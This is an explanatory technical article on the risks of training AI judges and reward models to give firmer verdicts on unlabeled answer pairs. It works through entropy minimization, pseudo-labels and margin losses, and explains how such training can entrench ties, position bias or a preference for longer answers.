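# Risks of training AI judges to be more decisive on unlabeled data

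## Judges, confidence and unlabeled data

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the answers of other AI models. It may score a single answer or pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use judges to rank systems, select training data and train new models, because people cannot grade enough answers for this work. But judges are often undecided. Many of their verdicts are ties, and some reverse when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. One remedy is to train the judge further on unlabeled data, meaning answers that nobody has graded, with an objective that pushes it towards firmer verdicts. This training is cheap, but it doesn't check whether the verdicts are right, so it can make the judge firmer in its mistakes as well as in its correct verdicts.

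Most judges are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Each judge receives the request, the answers and written grading instructions. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), listed two main benefits of using these judges, which were that they scale and that they explain their scores. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments.

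A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a number. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes its best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models also filter training data, and in best-of-N sampling they select one answer out of N candidates. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes another use, labeling answer pairs for methods that train a language model directly on preferences. In all these uses, the judge's errors carry over into a ranking, a dataset or another model's behavior.

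### Margins, probabilities and entropy

The standard link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the judge's scores for two answers, and let the margin m be r(A) − r(B). Then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The last expression is the logistic function of the margin m. The sign of m gives the verdict, and its size determines the confidence. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 0.41 gives 60%, and 4.6 gives 99%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

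When people have labeled the pairs, training minimizes log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is now the score of the answer they chose minus the score of the one they rejected. This loss is large when the judge scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. An unlabeled pair has no chosen answer, so the objectives for such pairs use the judge's own preference instead.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a verdict with probability p it is

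H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to 1 bit at 50%, 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Entropy minimization is training that lowers this quantity on unlabeled inputs. The formula gives the same value for p and for 1 − p, so near-certainty about the worse answer has exactly the same low entropy as near-certainty about the better one.

### Decisiveness, discrimination and calibration

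Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, picks the better answer in 70 of them, and reports 60% confidence every time. After further training, it reports 99% confidence every time, but its verdicts are all the same as before.

The judge's decisiveness, the distance of its verdicts from a tie, has risen sharply. Its discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate better answers from worse ones, is unchanged at 70 pairs out of 100. Its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, has become much worse, going from 10 points underconfident to 29 points overconfident. It now makes 30 confident errors, where a calibrated judge with the same confidence would make about one. The loss from the previous section, averaged over the 100 pairs, rises from 0.63 to 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 a judge would score by returning 50% on every pair.

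Measurements on current judges also show that the most decisive judge is not always the one that agrees best with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran five judges on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems, and showed each judge every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most decisive, with ties on 11.6% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tied on 14.9%. But Flash-Lite agreed better with the human votes, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.30 against 0.20 for Opus. More ties did not always go with better agreement either, since GPT-6 Luna tied most often (22.1%) and agreed least (0.05). Each pair was judged against one voter's preference, and Han and Kim warn that closer agreement with voters does not show that a judge's verdicts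 are more correct.

Stability is just as poor a guide to whether a judge is right, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 despite a strong bias towards answers in one position. Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Raw agreement can also make judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51.

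### Why developers want decisive judges

Ties cause practical problems, and *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what removing them achieves. It starts from the usual protocol, in which a judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and any disagreement counts as a tie. Verdicts from this protocol often contradict one another. The judge may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or it may tie A with B and B with C but pick a winner between A and C. Most of the contradictions that Wang and colleagues found came from ties.

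Their remedy requires no training. It adds up the probabilities that the judge gives each outcome in the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. For example, a judge might give 55% to A, 40% to B and 5% to a tie in the first order, then 15%, 80% and 5% in the reversed order. The usual protocol records a tie because the two winners differ. With the remedy, A totals 70 and B totals 120, so B wins. A second version measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under the model, and keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity.

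With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of five-answer sets containing a contradiction fell from 15.22% to 4.40%, while exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%. The smallest judge, Llama-3.2-3B, improved more on both measures, with contradictions falling from 54.69% to 17.76% and agreement rising from 72.06% to 78.91%. These accuracy gains need careful interpretation because the metric counts a tie as an error when a pair has a true order, so replacing each tie with a coin toss would get about half of those pairs right. Consistency is also easy to achieve, since a judge that ranked answers purely by length would never contradict itself. TrustJudge does show that a judge's probabilities can hold usable information that its recorded verdicts discard. Wang and colleagues still recommend a small tolerance within which a pair stays tied.

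A more technical reason comes from reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly. This is because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training speed depends on reward variance, which is how far apart the scores are for answers the language model is likely to produce. If the variance is small, the training signal is nearly flat. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward with high variance sometimes worked better than the true reward.

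This supports separating answers more than it supports raising confidence across the board. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², but Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly normalize rewards, which cancels the factor. After normalization, the judge in the example above, whose margins all grew about elevenfold, would add nothing new to a language model's training. Training the judge helps only if it widens the right gaps relative to the others.

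The remaining reason is that labels are hard to get. Human preference data is expensive, whereas a language model can generate unlabeled answer pairs almost without limit. He and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for training reward models on unlabeled pairs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that as models reach or pass expert level in specialized fields, reliable labels become increasingly hard to obtain at any price. In those fields, it is also hard to tell whether a newly confident judge is right.

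### The cluster assumption

Unlabeled data cannot improve a classifier unless something connects the distribution of the inputs to their labels. The classic candidate is the cluster assumption, which Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state in two equivalent forms in *Semi-Supervised Learning*: points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, and the boundary between classes should run through a region where data is sparse. Their example is telling handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. An image on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, and people rarely write zeros that way. If a classifier is unsure about a large group of ordinary images, its boundary probably cuts through a cluster, and moving the boundary into the nearest gap makes the classifier more confident and more accurate.

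Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), turned this idea into a training objective. They began by showing that under ordinary maximum-likelihood training unlabeled examples have no effect at all on a classifier that models only the label given the input. They then added a prior belief that the classes overlap little, which leads to the criterion

C = L − λH,

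where L is the log-likelihood of the labeled examples, H is the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled ones, and λ sets how much the unlabeled part counts. Training maximizes C, so it fits the labels and lowers the entropy together.

On artificial data with two bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions, the classifier trained with unlabeled data had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without unlabeled data and 10.4% for one trained with every label known. Unlabeled data helped most when the classes hardly overlapped, as the theory predicts.

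Another of Grandvalet and Bengio's experiments bears more directly on judges. They kept the two clusters but drew the true class boundary through the middle of each, so the gap between clusters carried no information about the label. A rival method that modeled the clusters explicitly grew steadily worse as unlabeled data accumulated, while entropy minimization performed almost exactly like training on the labels alone. This was because they chose λ, the weight on the entropy term, by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the labeled data to test on. The chosen values were close to zero, which in effect removed the entropy term. A developer who has no labels cannot use cross-validation to set λ this way.

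The assumption has since been applied well beyond handwriting. He et al. (2026) trace it from the low-density principle in Chapelle and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005), through entropy minimization and pseudo-labels (a model's own predictions used as if they were true labels), to recent methods that reward language models for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. In the confidence methods, the assumption has become that higher confidence goes with correctness. All of these methods sharpen the model's distribution, moving probability towards the outputs it already favors.

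### What a cluster of answer pairs would be

For a judge that compares answers, each data point is a pair of answers, the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better", and the boundary consists of pairs whose answers are equally good. The low-density assumption therefore requires near-ties to be rare.

Near-ties are often the most common case. If a language model generates two answers independently for the same request, and f is the probability density of their quality, then the density of the quality difference at a value d is the integral of f(q)f(q + d) over q. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is largest at d = 0, an exact tie, whatever the shape of f. Comparing answers from different systems produces fewer near-ties when one system is clearly stronger, but many systems are close in quality. In Han and Kim's sample, 10 of 33 pairs of systems had no significant winner after about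 120 human votes per pair.

Answer pairs do form clusters on tasks with right and wrong answers, but there are three: pairs where only the first answer is right, pairs where only the second is right, and ties, where both are right or both are wrong. If a model solves a problem half the time, a quarter of its pairs fall in each of the first two clusters and half are ties. If it succeeds nine times in ten, 82% are ties. The sparse regions lie on either side of the tie cluster, but a judge with two possible verdicts has its boundary in the middle of that cluster. An objective that rewards confidence will therefore split tied pairs, which have no correct order.

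The quality of most writing and advice varies by degree, so even three clusters may be too many. Chapelle and colleagues defend their assumption partly by arguing that people would be unlikely to have divided a densely populated continuum into classes. They think it is less clear that the underlying idea helps in regression, where the target is a number. A reward model's score for an essay is closer to that case than to classifying a handwritten digit. A judge also has no direct access to quality. It works on learned features of the text, and a gap in those features may reflect length or formatting instead.

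Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 50% can mean that the two answers are equally good or that the judge cannot tell which is better. Training the judge to be more confident makes sense only in the second case. Malik and colleagues built a test for the first case, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. The leading judges in their comparison scored from about 67 to 91 out of 100 on this test. Training a judge to widen its margins on unlabeled pairs would separate red from green, which are both correct, as readily as it would separate red from brown, which is wrong.

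Judges that can declare a tie avoid forcing that choice. *TODO* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to wins, ties and losses and reports better results than the binary version. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a similar approach, but lists the lack of human preference data that records ties as its main limitation. Developers therefore have few labels for what may be the largest cluster.

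## How each training objective changes a judge's scores

Entropy minimization, hard pseudo-labels and margin maximization are the three main ways to make a judge more decisive on unlabeled pairs. All three widen the judge's margin in favor of the response it already prefers. They differ in how strongly they do this at each level of confidence, and this determines which pairs influence training most.

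### The push on a single margin

Training changes a judge's parameters in small steps that lower a loss. The effect of a loss on one pair depends on how steeply the loss changes with the margin m. The push is the negative of that slope, so a positive push raises m and a negative push lowers it. Suppose the judge prefers the first answer, so m is positive and its confidence p, the logistic function of m, is above 50%.

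Entropy minimization uses the entropy H(p) as the loss. With natural logarithms, the slope of H with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), or −m, and the slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes and reversing the sign gives a push of m·p(1 − p).

Hard pseudo-labeling treats the judge's own verdict as the label and applies the standard loss for labeled pairs, log(1 + exp(−m)), which gives a push of 1 − p.

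The simplest form of margin maximization has the loss −m, so its push is 1 at every margin. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) proposed a loss for image classifiers that reduces to this one when there are two classes.

If the judge prefers the second answer, m is negative, and each push has the same size in the opposite direction. The entropy push, for example, has size |m|·p(1 − p).

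| Margin m | Confidence p | Entropy | Hard pseudo-label | Linear margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.475 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.269 | 1 |
| 1.54 | 82.3% | 0.224 | 0.177 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.136 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 1 |

Entropy minimization pushes a judge's scores hardest when the judge is about 82% confident, and hardly at all near a tie. Pseudo-labels push hardest near a tie, and less hard than entropy minimization above about 78% confidence. Mummadi and colleagues consider the strong push near a tie a defect, because the model's own labels are least reliable there. The defect may be worse for judges than for classifiers, since so many of the pairs judges compare are near-ties.

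These differences add up over a training run. If an optimizer moved a single margin directly, at a speed equal to the push, raising the margin from 0.1 to 1 would take 0.9 units of time with the linear loss, 2.5 with pseudo-labels and 9.7 with entropy. Raising it from 1 to 6 would take 5 units with the linear loss, 88 with entropy and 406 with pseudo-labels. All three losses keep pushing however large the margin gets, but the push from entropy and pseudo-labels becomes very small. The linear loss's push stays constant and the loss has no minimum, so only something outside the loss can stop the margin from growing.

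Mummadi and colleagues wanted this constant push because they regard confident predictions as the most trustworthy. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. After five passes over images with heavy Gaussian noise, a standard classifier reached 41.4% accuracy with the linear loss and 34.0% with entropy. Both runs included a term that discouraged identical predictions. On undamaged photographs, where the classifier was already accurate, the linear loss lowered its accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Entropy minimization lowered it less, presumably because most predictions were already so confident that it pushed them only weakly.

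### Soft labels, thresholds and caps

A soft pseudo-label keeps the judge's probability instead of rounding it to a verdict. If the label gives the first answer probability q and the judge gives it p, the push is q − p. When the judge labels a pair with its current parameters, q equals p, so the push is zero. For example, a judge that gives the first answer a 60% probability gets a target of 60%, which it already matches.

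Entropy minimization looks almost identical, since its loss is also the mismatch between the judge's prediction and a target equal to that prediction. However, its target moves with the parameters, and this movement produces the whole push of m·p(1 − p), because the loss is lower when the target is closer to certainty.

Soft labels start to push the judge's scores once a developer sharpens them. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes pseudo-labels and entropy minimization with one formula that divides the scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a margin of 1, halving the label's temperature raises the target from 73% to 88% and creates a push of 0.15. Doubling it lowers the target to 62% and creates a push of −0.11, which moves the judge towards a tie. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft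 label becomes a hard one, as *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) notes. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that pseudo-labels and entropy minimization coincide for a simplified loss when the model relabels the data after every step.

Another common adjustment is a confidence threshold, which excludes pairs on which the judge is unsure, including the near-ties that would otherwise dominate training. With hard pseudo-labels and a 90% threshold, training uses only pairs with margins above 2.2, and the loss gradient on each margin is at most 0.1 in magnitude. But the threshold keeps every confident error, and a judge that reported 60% confidence on every pair would learn nothing.

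Rusak and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on ImageNet-C. With hard pseudo-labels, the classifiers' corruption error (lower is better) was 53.8 with no threshold, 51.9 with a 50% threshold and 52.4 with a 90% threshold. Those classifiers chose among 1,000 categories, and the leading category often has a probability below 50%. A judge with two verdicts always gives the leading one at least 50%, so the 50% threshold that worked best on ImageNet-C would exclude nothing.

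A margin cap sets the push to zero once a margin is large enough. The evidence for caps comes from labeled pairs and from models that answer questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO applies the standard labeled-pair loss to its own kind of margin, so its push never reaches zero either. The paper's cap falls as the original model's uncertainty rises, from 3.8 when the model was certain to about 1.4 when it was most uncertain. For a judge, those margins would mean 98% and 80% confidence.

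They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, for ten passes over the data and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. After eight passes, the uncapped model gave 2,409 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while the capped model gave 1,559, or 35% fewer. The capped model was also more accurate, at 47.6% against 43.8%. After one pass, the cap had made almost no difference because few margins had reached it. The capped model's calibration still worsened with training, as its calibration error, for which 0 is perfect, rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten. In a judge trained on unlabeled data, a cap would limit the confidence of a wrong verdict but would not correct it.

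### Larger scores, same verdicts

Multiplying all of a judge's scores by the same positive number multiplies every margin by that number and changes no signs, so all verdicts and rankings stay the same. Yet all three losses fall if the number is greater than 1. Rescaling alone could have taken the earlier judge from 60% to 99% confidence with the same verdicts. If a developer counts margins below a fixed tolerance as ties, enlarging the scores will also turn some ties into verdicts without adding any information about those pairs.

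*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) observed this in an image classifier trained with Tent, a widely used method that minimizes entropy on the images a model receives in use. The overall size of the classifier's scores grew rapidly during training. Mummadi and colleagues froze the top layers of their networks to keep the scores at roughly the same scale, although they expected confidence could still become too high. The 2020 work on spurious features rescales the model's weights to a fixed length after every step.

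A direct push also keeps the leading option ahead when a judge has more than two options. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that a step that lowers entropy by adjusting the scores directly always widens the gap between the leading option and every other. The push on an option with probability p is p(ln p + H), where H is the entropy of the judge's probabilities. For a judge that gives 50% to a tie, 30% to the first answer and 20% to the second, the pushes are +0.168, −0.052 and −0.116. Entropy minimization would therefore make this judge more confident in the tie and so less decisive.

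### How a push on one pair changes another

A judge computes all its margins from the same parameters, so changing the margin on one pair also changes the margins on others. Unlabeled training with these losses can change verdicts only through this side effect, which can raise or lower accuracy. If training could adjust each margin separately, these losses would never change a verdict.

The simplest case is a judge that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. If d is the list of feature differences between the two answers in a pair, and w is the list of weights, the margin is w·d. A push of size g on pair 1 changes the weights by a multiple of g·d₁, which changes the margin of pair 2 by the same multiple of g(d₁·d₂). The second margin rises if the answers in the two pairs differ in similar ways and falls if they differ in opposite ways. Rusak and colleagues analyzed such a model with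 only two data points, and the model's predictions about which temperatures keep training stable broadly held for a real image classifier. In a neural network the features also change during training, but the same rule holds for small steps if d is replaced by the slope of the margin with respect to each parameter.

For example, a judge might weight two features, accuracy and length, at 0.5 each. In a clear pair, the first answer is more accurate by 2 units and equally long, so the margin is 1. In a close pair, the first answer is more accurate by 1 unit but shorter by 1.2, so the margin is −0.1, and the judge wrongly scores the longer answer higher. The table shows what one training step of size 0.5 does to the close pair.

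| Loss | Change due to the clear pair | Change due to the close pair itself | New margin of the close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.197 | −0.030 | +0.066 |
| Hard pseudo-label | +0.269 | −0.580 | −0.411 |
| Linear margin | +1.000 | −1.220 | −0.320 |

Entropy minimization corrects the mistake on the close pair because it pushes the clear pair much harder. The other two losses make the mistake worse, but all three would correct it if there were three clear pairs for each close one.

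If the names of the two features are swapped, the first answer in the clear pair is 2 units longer and equally accurate. In the close pair, the judge correctly but narrowly prefers the more accurate answer to the longer one. All the numbers stay the same, but entropy minimization now turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. None of the three losses distinguishes the two cases.

### One verdict for everything

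The extreme form of this spread is a judge that gives every pair the same verdict. A judge that always chose the first answer with complete certainty would have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. In *Entropy Minimization vs. Diversity Maximization for Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe low entropy as necessary but not sufficient for low error, since a perfect classifier and a constant one both achieve it. They add a term that favors varied predictions, because entropy minimization alone often puts nearly everything in one class.

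A judge that reads both answers together can reach this state through its position bias, which adds a constant to every margin. Training raises this constant after each verdict for the first answer and lowers it after each verdict for the second. A judge like Qwen 3 8B, which prefers one position 69% of the time, would have its bias pushed towards that position by the linear loss, with an average push of 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 per pair. As the bias grows, the verdicts on close pairs switch to the preferred position, which makes the push stronger.

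A reward model that scores each answer separately can't develop this fault, because swapping the answers reverses its margin. But its scores can still come to depend entirely on one feature, such as length. A judge that grades single answers from 1 to 10 has another trivial solution, giving every answer the same grade with complete certainty, which would make every comparison a tie.

Kang and Guo prove a related result about collapse. If every input in a batch has the same leading class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy measured with natural logarithms. At an average entropy of 0.1, that class has an average probability of at least 90%, and further training pushes it towards 100%. Image damage can create this situation by making the internal features of different images more alike. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026)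 describes a similar process in medical images, in which a change in the data partly merges the clusters while the class boundary stays in place, and entropy minimization then strengthens the classes that were already dominant.

The loss keeps improving during this failure, so an improving loss can't be used to rule it out. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) even treats very low entropy as a sign of collapse and restores the original parameters when a running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold.

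### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy minimization has a built-in brake, and Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, isolated it by splitting the entropy into two terms. If zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability, then

H = −Σ pᵢzᵢ + log Σ exp(zᵢ).

Lowering the first term raises the scores of the leading classes, while lowering the second holds high scores down. For a judge with two verdicts, the first term pushes the margin by (p − ½) + m·p(1 − p), and the second by −(p − ½). At a margin of 3, these are 0.588 and −0.453, which leaves the net push of 0.136 shown in the first table. Without the second term, the push would level off at one half as the margin grows, instead of fading to zero. With two verdicts, the first term is also the same, up to a constant factor, as another loss that Mummadi and colleagues proposed, a softer version of the linear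 loss.

Ma and colleagues trace two weaknesses to the way ordinary entropy minimization ties these terms together. The first is "reward collapse", in which the push on an example disappears as the classifier's confidence in its prediction approaches 100%. "Reward" here means the push on a class's score and is unrelated to reward models. The second is "easy-class bias", in which training favors classes that are already dominant or easy to recognize. On noisy images with equal numbers in every class, a classifier trained by entropy minimization predicted some classes far more often than others.

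Their replacement, AdaDEM, changes both terms. It divides each example's loss by the total size of the first term's gradient, so that confident examples keep their influence. It replaces the second term with a running average of the model's past predictions for each predicted class, which counteracts the dominant classes. Ma and colleagues also tested a version that keeps both terms but tunes their settings using labels for about 20% of the test data. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which either started afresh for each type of image damage or went through all 15 types in sequence.

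| Training | ResNet-50, separate | ResNet-50, in sequence | ViT-B/16, separate | ViT-B/16, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Entropy minimization | 40.0% | 31.2% | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| First term only | 41.7% | 36.1% | 48.6% | 63.0% |
| Both terms, tuned with labels | 41.8% | 39.0% | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| AdaDEM | 44.8% | 37.7% | 61.5% | 63.2% |

Removing the brake improved scores in three of the four settings and lowered them by 4.5 points in the other. AdaDEM beat ordinary entropy minimization in all four, but it scored below the version tuned with labels when the image damage changed over time. AdaDEM makes two changes: it corrects for dominant classes and restores the influence of confident examples. In every setting, the correction alone helped at least as much as the restored influence alone. For ViT-B/16 on separate types of damage, the correction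 added 5.0 points and the restored influence added 0.9.

AdaDEM also helped when some labels were available. Using it instead of ordinary entropy minimization raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs) and from 76.5% to 83.7% on EuroSat (satellite images). Adding it to stronger methods for learning from few labels brought smaller gains and a few slight drops. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that changing the loss function cannot solve every problem of training a model on its own predictions.

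Whether these repairs would help a judge depends on what its confident verdicts are based on. Giving confident examples more influence is useful if the judge is mostly right about them, but it also strengthens confident errors, as the example with the exchanged features shows. Correcting for dominant classes could reduce a position bias, because the judge's classes are "first" and "second". It would do much less to reduce a preference for longer answers. If the answers appear in random order, a judge that always chooses the longer one picks the first about half the time, so neither class dominates.

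## When sharpening removes a spurious feature and when it strengthens it

Training a judge on unlabeled answers may decrease or increase the weight it gives to length. The two-feature example in the previous section produced both outcomes from the same numbers. Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that sharpening always reduces the weight on a spurious feature under certain conditions, and can shrink it to zero, even though nobody labels an example or identifies the spurious feature. Pairs of AI answers break some of these conditions, mainly because so many pairs are ties.

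### A classifier with a useful feature and a spurious one

The classifier in the proof has two labels, +1 and −1, and scores each input with a weighted sum:

m = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂.

Here x₁ stands for the features that determine the label, and x₂ for the spurious ones. A developer first trains the classifier on labeled data in which x₂ correlates with the label, so the classifier learns to use both. The developer then continues training on unlabeled data in which x₂ is independent of both the label and x₁ and follows a bell curve centered on zero. Any weight on x₂ there only adds noise to the margin. For a judge first trained on human choices that favored longer answers, x₁ could be the difference in quality between two answers and x₂ the difference in length.

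The unlabeled loss is the average of exp(−|m|), where m is the margin. This quantity equals 1 at a tie and falls towards 0 as the margin grows in either direction. It stays within a constant factor of entropy and makes the proof easier. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weight vector to length 1.

Pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization coincide in this setting if the classifier relabels the data after every step (Proposition 2.1), because the ordinary loss for a pseudo-label, exp(−m·sign(m)), equals exp(−|m|). Developers usually relabel much less often. Chen and colleagues also simulated that case, with 50 passes over the data between relabelings and a filter that dropped the least confident examples. Both methods still raised accuracy from 95.9% to the best achievable 97.5% and reduced the weights on two spurious features from 0.33 to 0.

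### Why confident examples remove noise and undecided ones add it

No term in the loss penalizes the spurious weight, so when that weight shrinks, it is because exp(−|m|) is curved. Suppose the signal alone gives each of two examples a margin of 2, where the loss is 0.135. If the spurious feature raises one margin to 3 and lowers the other to 1, the average loss rises to 0.209, so training can lower the loss by removing the spurious feature.

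At a margin of 0 the effect is the opposite. The loss there is 1, its highest possible value, and training can reduce it to 0.368 by adding noise that moves the two margins to +1 and −1. Whether the spurious weight grows or shrinks therefore depends on the balance between clear examples, which push it down, and undecided examples, which push it up.

Theorem 3.1 gives conditions under which sharpening removes the spurious feature. The signal must come in clusters that each have a single peak and are neither too wide nor too narrow. The clusters must also lie far enough from the class boundary that some classifier could achieve a low loss using the signal alone. The starting classifier must already have a low loss and put substantial weight on the signal, and the spurious feature must account for only a little of the variation in its margins. With small enough steps, the weight on the spurious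 feature then falls below any chosen level ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of unlabeled examples in the guarantee grows as 1/ε⁴, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller weight takes ten thousand times as many examples.

The theorem does not bound the final accuracy, but a second theorem does for a simpler case, in which the signal is a single number that follows a bell curve around each label. In that case, training reaches the best possible weights if the starting error is low enough.

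Chen and colleagues also give two examples of failure. In Example 3.1, the classifier ignores the signal, so every margin comes from the spurious feature. Increasing the spurious weight moves every margin further from zero, which lowers the loss. A classifier is unlikely to ignore the signal across a whole dataset, since it would then be no better than chance.

Example 3.2 is more worrying because the classifier looks excellent. It classifies most examples correctly with extreme confidence and gets no signal from a small remainder, so its average loss is low. But the loss is nearly flat for the confident majority, so those examples have almost no effect on the weights, and training on the undecided minority increases the spurious weight. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that clusters not be too narrow, which ensures a continuum between confident and undecided examples. A judge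 that compares answers to problems with right and wrong solutions can easily face this situation, since some pairs may be obvious and many exactly tied.

### Colored digits and hair color

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on neural networks. In one set of experiments, they colored handwritten digits so that color correlated with the digit in the labeled images but not in the unlabeled ones. In another, they trained a network to predict gender from photographs of celebrities, using labeled photographs in which all the men and none of the women were blond.

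| Task | How often color followed the label in the labeled data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Gender in photographs | 100% | 81% | 88% |

In the other images, color was random. The two experiments with ten digits differ by only two percentage points in the labeled data, yet entropy minimization improved one classifier and damaged the other. The damaged classifier had scored 98% on test images that kept the link between color and digit, so its developer would not have noticed the problem from such a test. A judge can pass a benchmark for the same reason if the benchmark shares the biases of the judge's training data.

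Successful runs also make some correct predictions wrong. In the task with two groups of digits, training corrected the classifier's predictions on 349 of 10,000 test images and introduced errors on 86 others.

The photograph experiment departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the network kept training on its labeled photographs alongside the unlabeled ones, which limited how far its predictions could drift. Second, blond hair was far more common among women in the 57,000 unlabeled photographs, as in the full collection, so the spurious feature was not independent of the label. This correlation was the reverse of the one in the labeled data, and it gave the network more evidence against the correlation it had learned than independence would have.

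### A judge that weighs quality and length

The same model shows how ties affect a judge. Let the margin be

m = a·(quality difference) + b·(length difference), with a² + b² = 1,

and let the loss be exp(−|m|). Length differences follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are unrelated to quality. In clear pairs, one answer is better by 2 units. All other pairs are exact ties in quality. The judge starts with b = 0.3, and the question is whether training has a reason to raise b to 0.5.

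| Pairs | Average loss at b = 0.3 | Average loss at b = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in quality | 0.799 | 0.699 | −0.100 |
| Clear, better by 2 | 0.155 | 0.200 | +0.045 |
| Clear, better by 5 | 0.009 | 0.015 | +0.006 |

When the clear pairs differ by 2, the higher length weight gives a lower loss once ties exceed about 31% of the data. When they differ by 5, the threshold is about 6%.

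The higher weight does most of its harm on close pairs. When one answer is better by half a unit, the judge picks the worse answer because it is longer 6% of the time at b = 0.3 and 19% of the time at b = 0.5. Yet the judge's loss is lower at b = 0.5, and it is more decisive on ties.

Easier pairs protect the judge less. The next table gives the slope of the loss as b rises from 0.3. A positive slope means the pair pushes the length weight down.

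| Quality difference | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.24 |
| 2 | +0.14 |
| 3 | +0.07 |
| 5 | +0.02 |

Pairs with a difference of about 1 protect the judge best. Their margins are large enough that noise raises the loss, and small enough that the loss is still sensitive to changes in the margin. A pair with a difference of 5 has a loss of only 0.009 at the start, so removing the noise barely lowers it. One tie cancels the effect of about four pairs with a difference of 2, or about 34 pairs with a difference of 5. Any pair with a difference below about 0.46 pushes the length weight up, as a tie does.

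If training takes small steps, it stops where these pushes balance. With clear pairs that differ by 2, training lowers the length weight from 0.3 to zero when there are no ties, and to about 0.17 when 10% of pairs are ties. Once ties exceed 21%, training raises the weight instead, and it reaches 0.5 at 42%. Above 75%, the weight on quality falls to zero and the judge compares length alone. Any share of exact ties leaves some weight on length, because exact ties form an infinitely narrow cluster at zero, which the theorem excludes.

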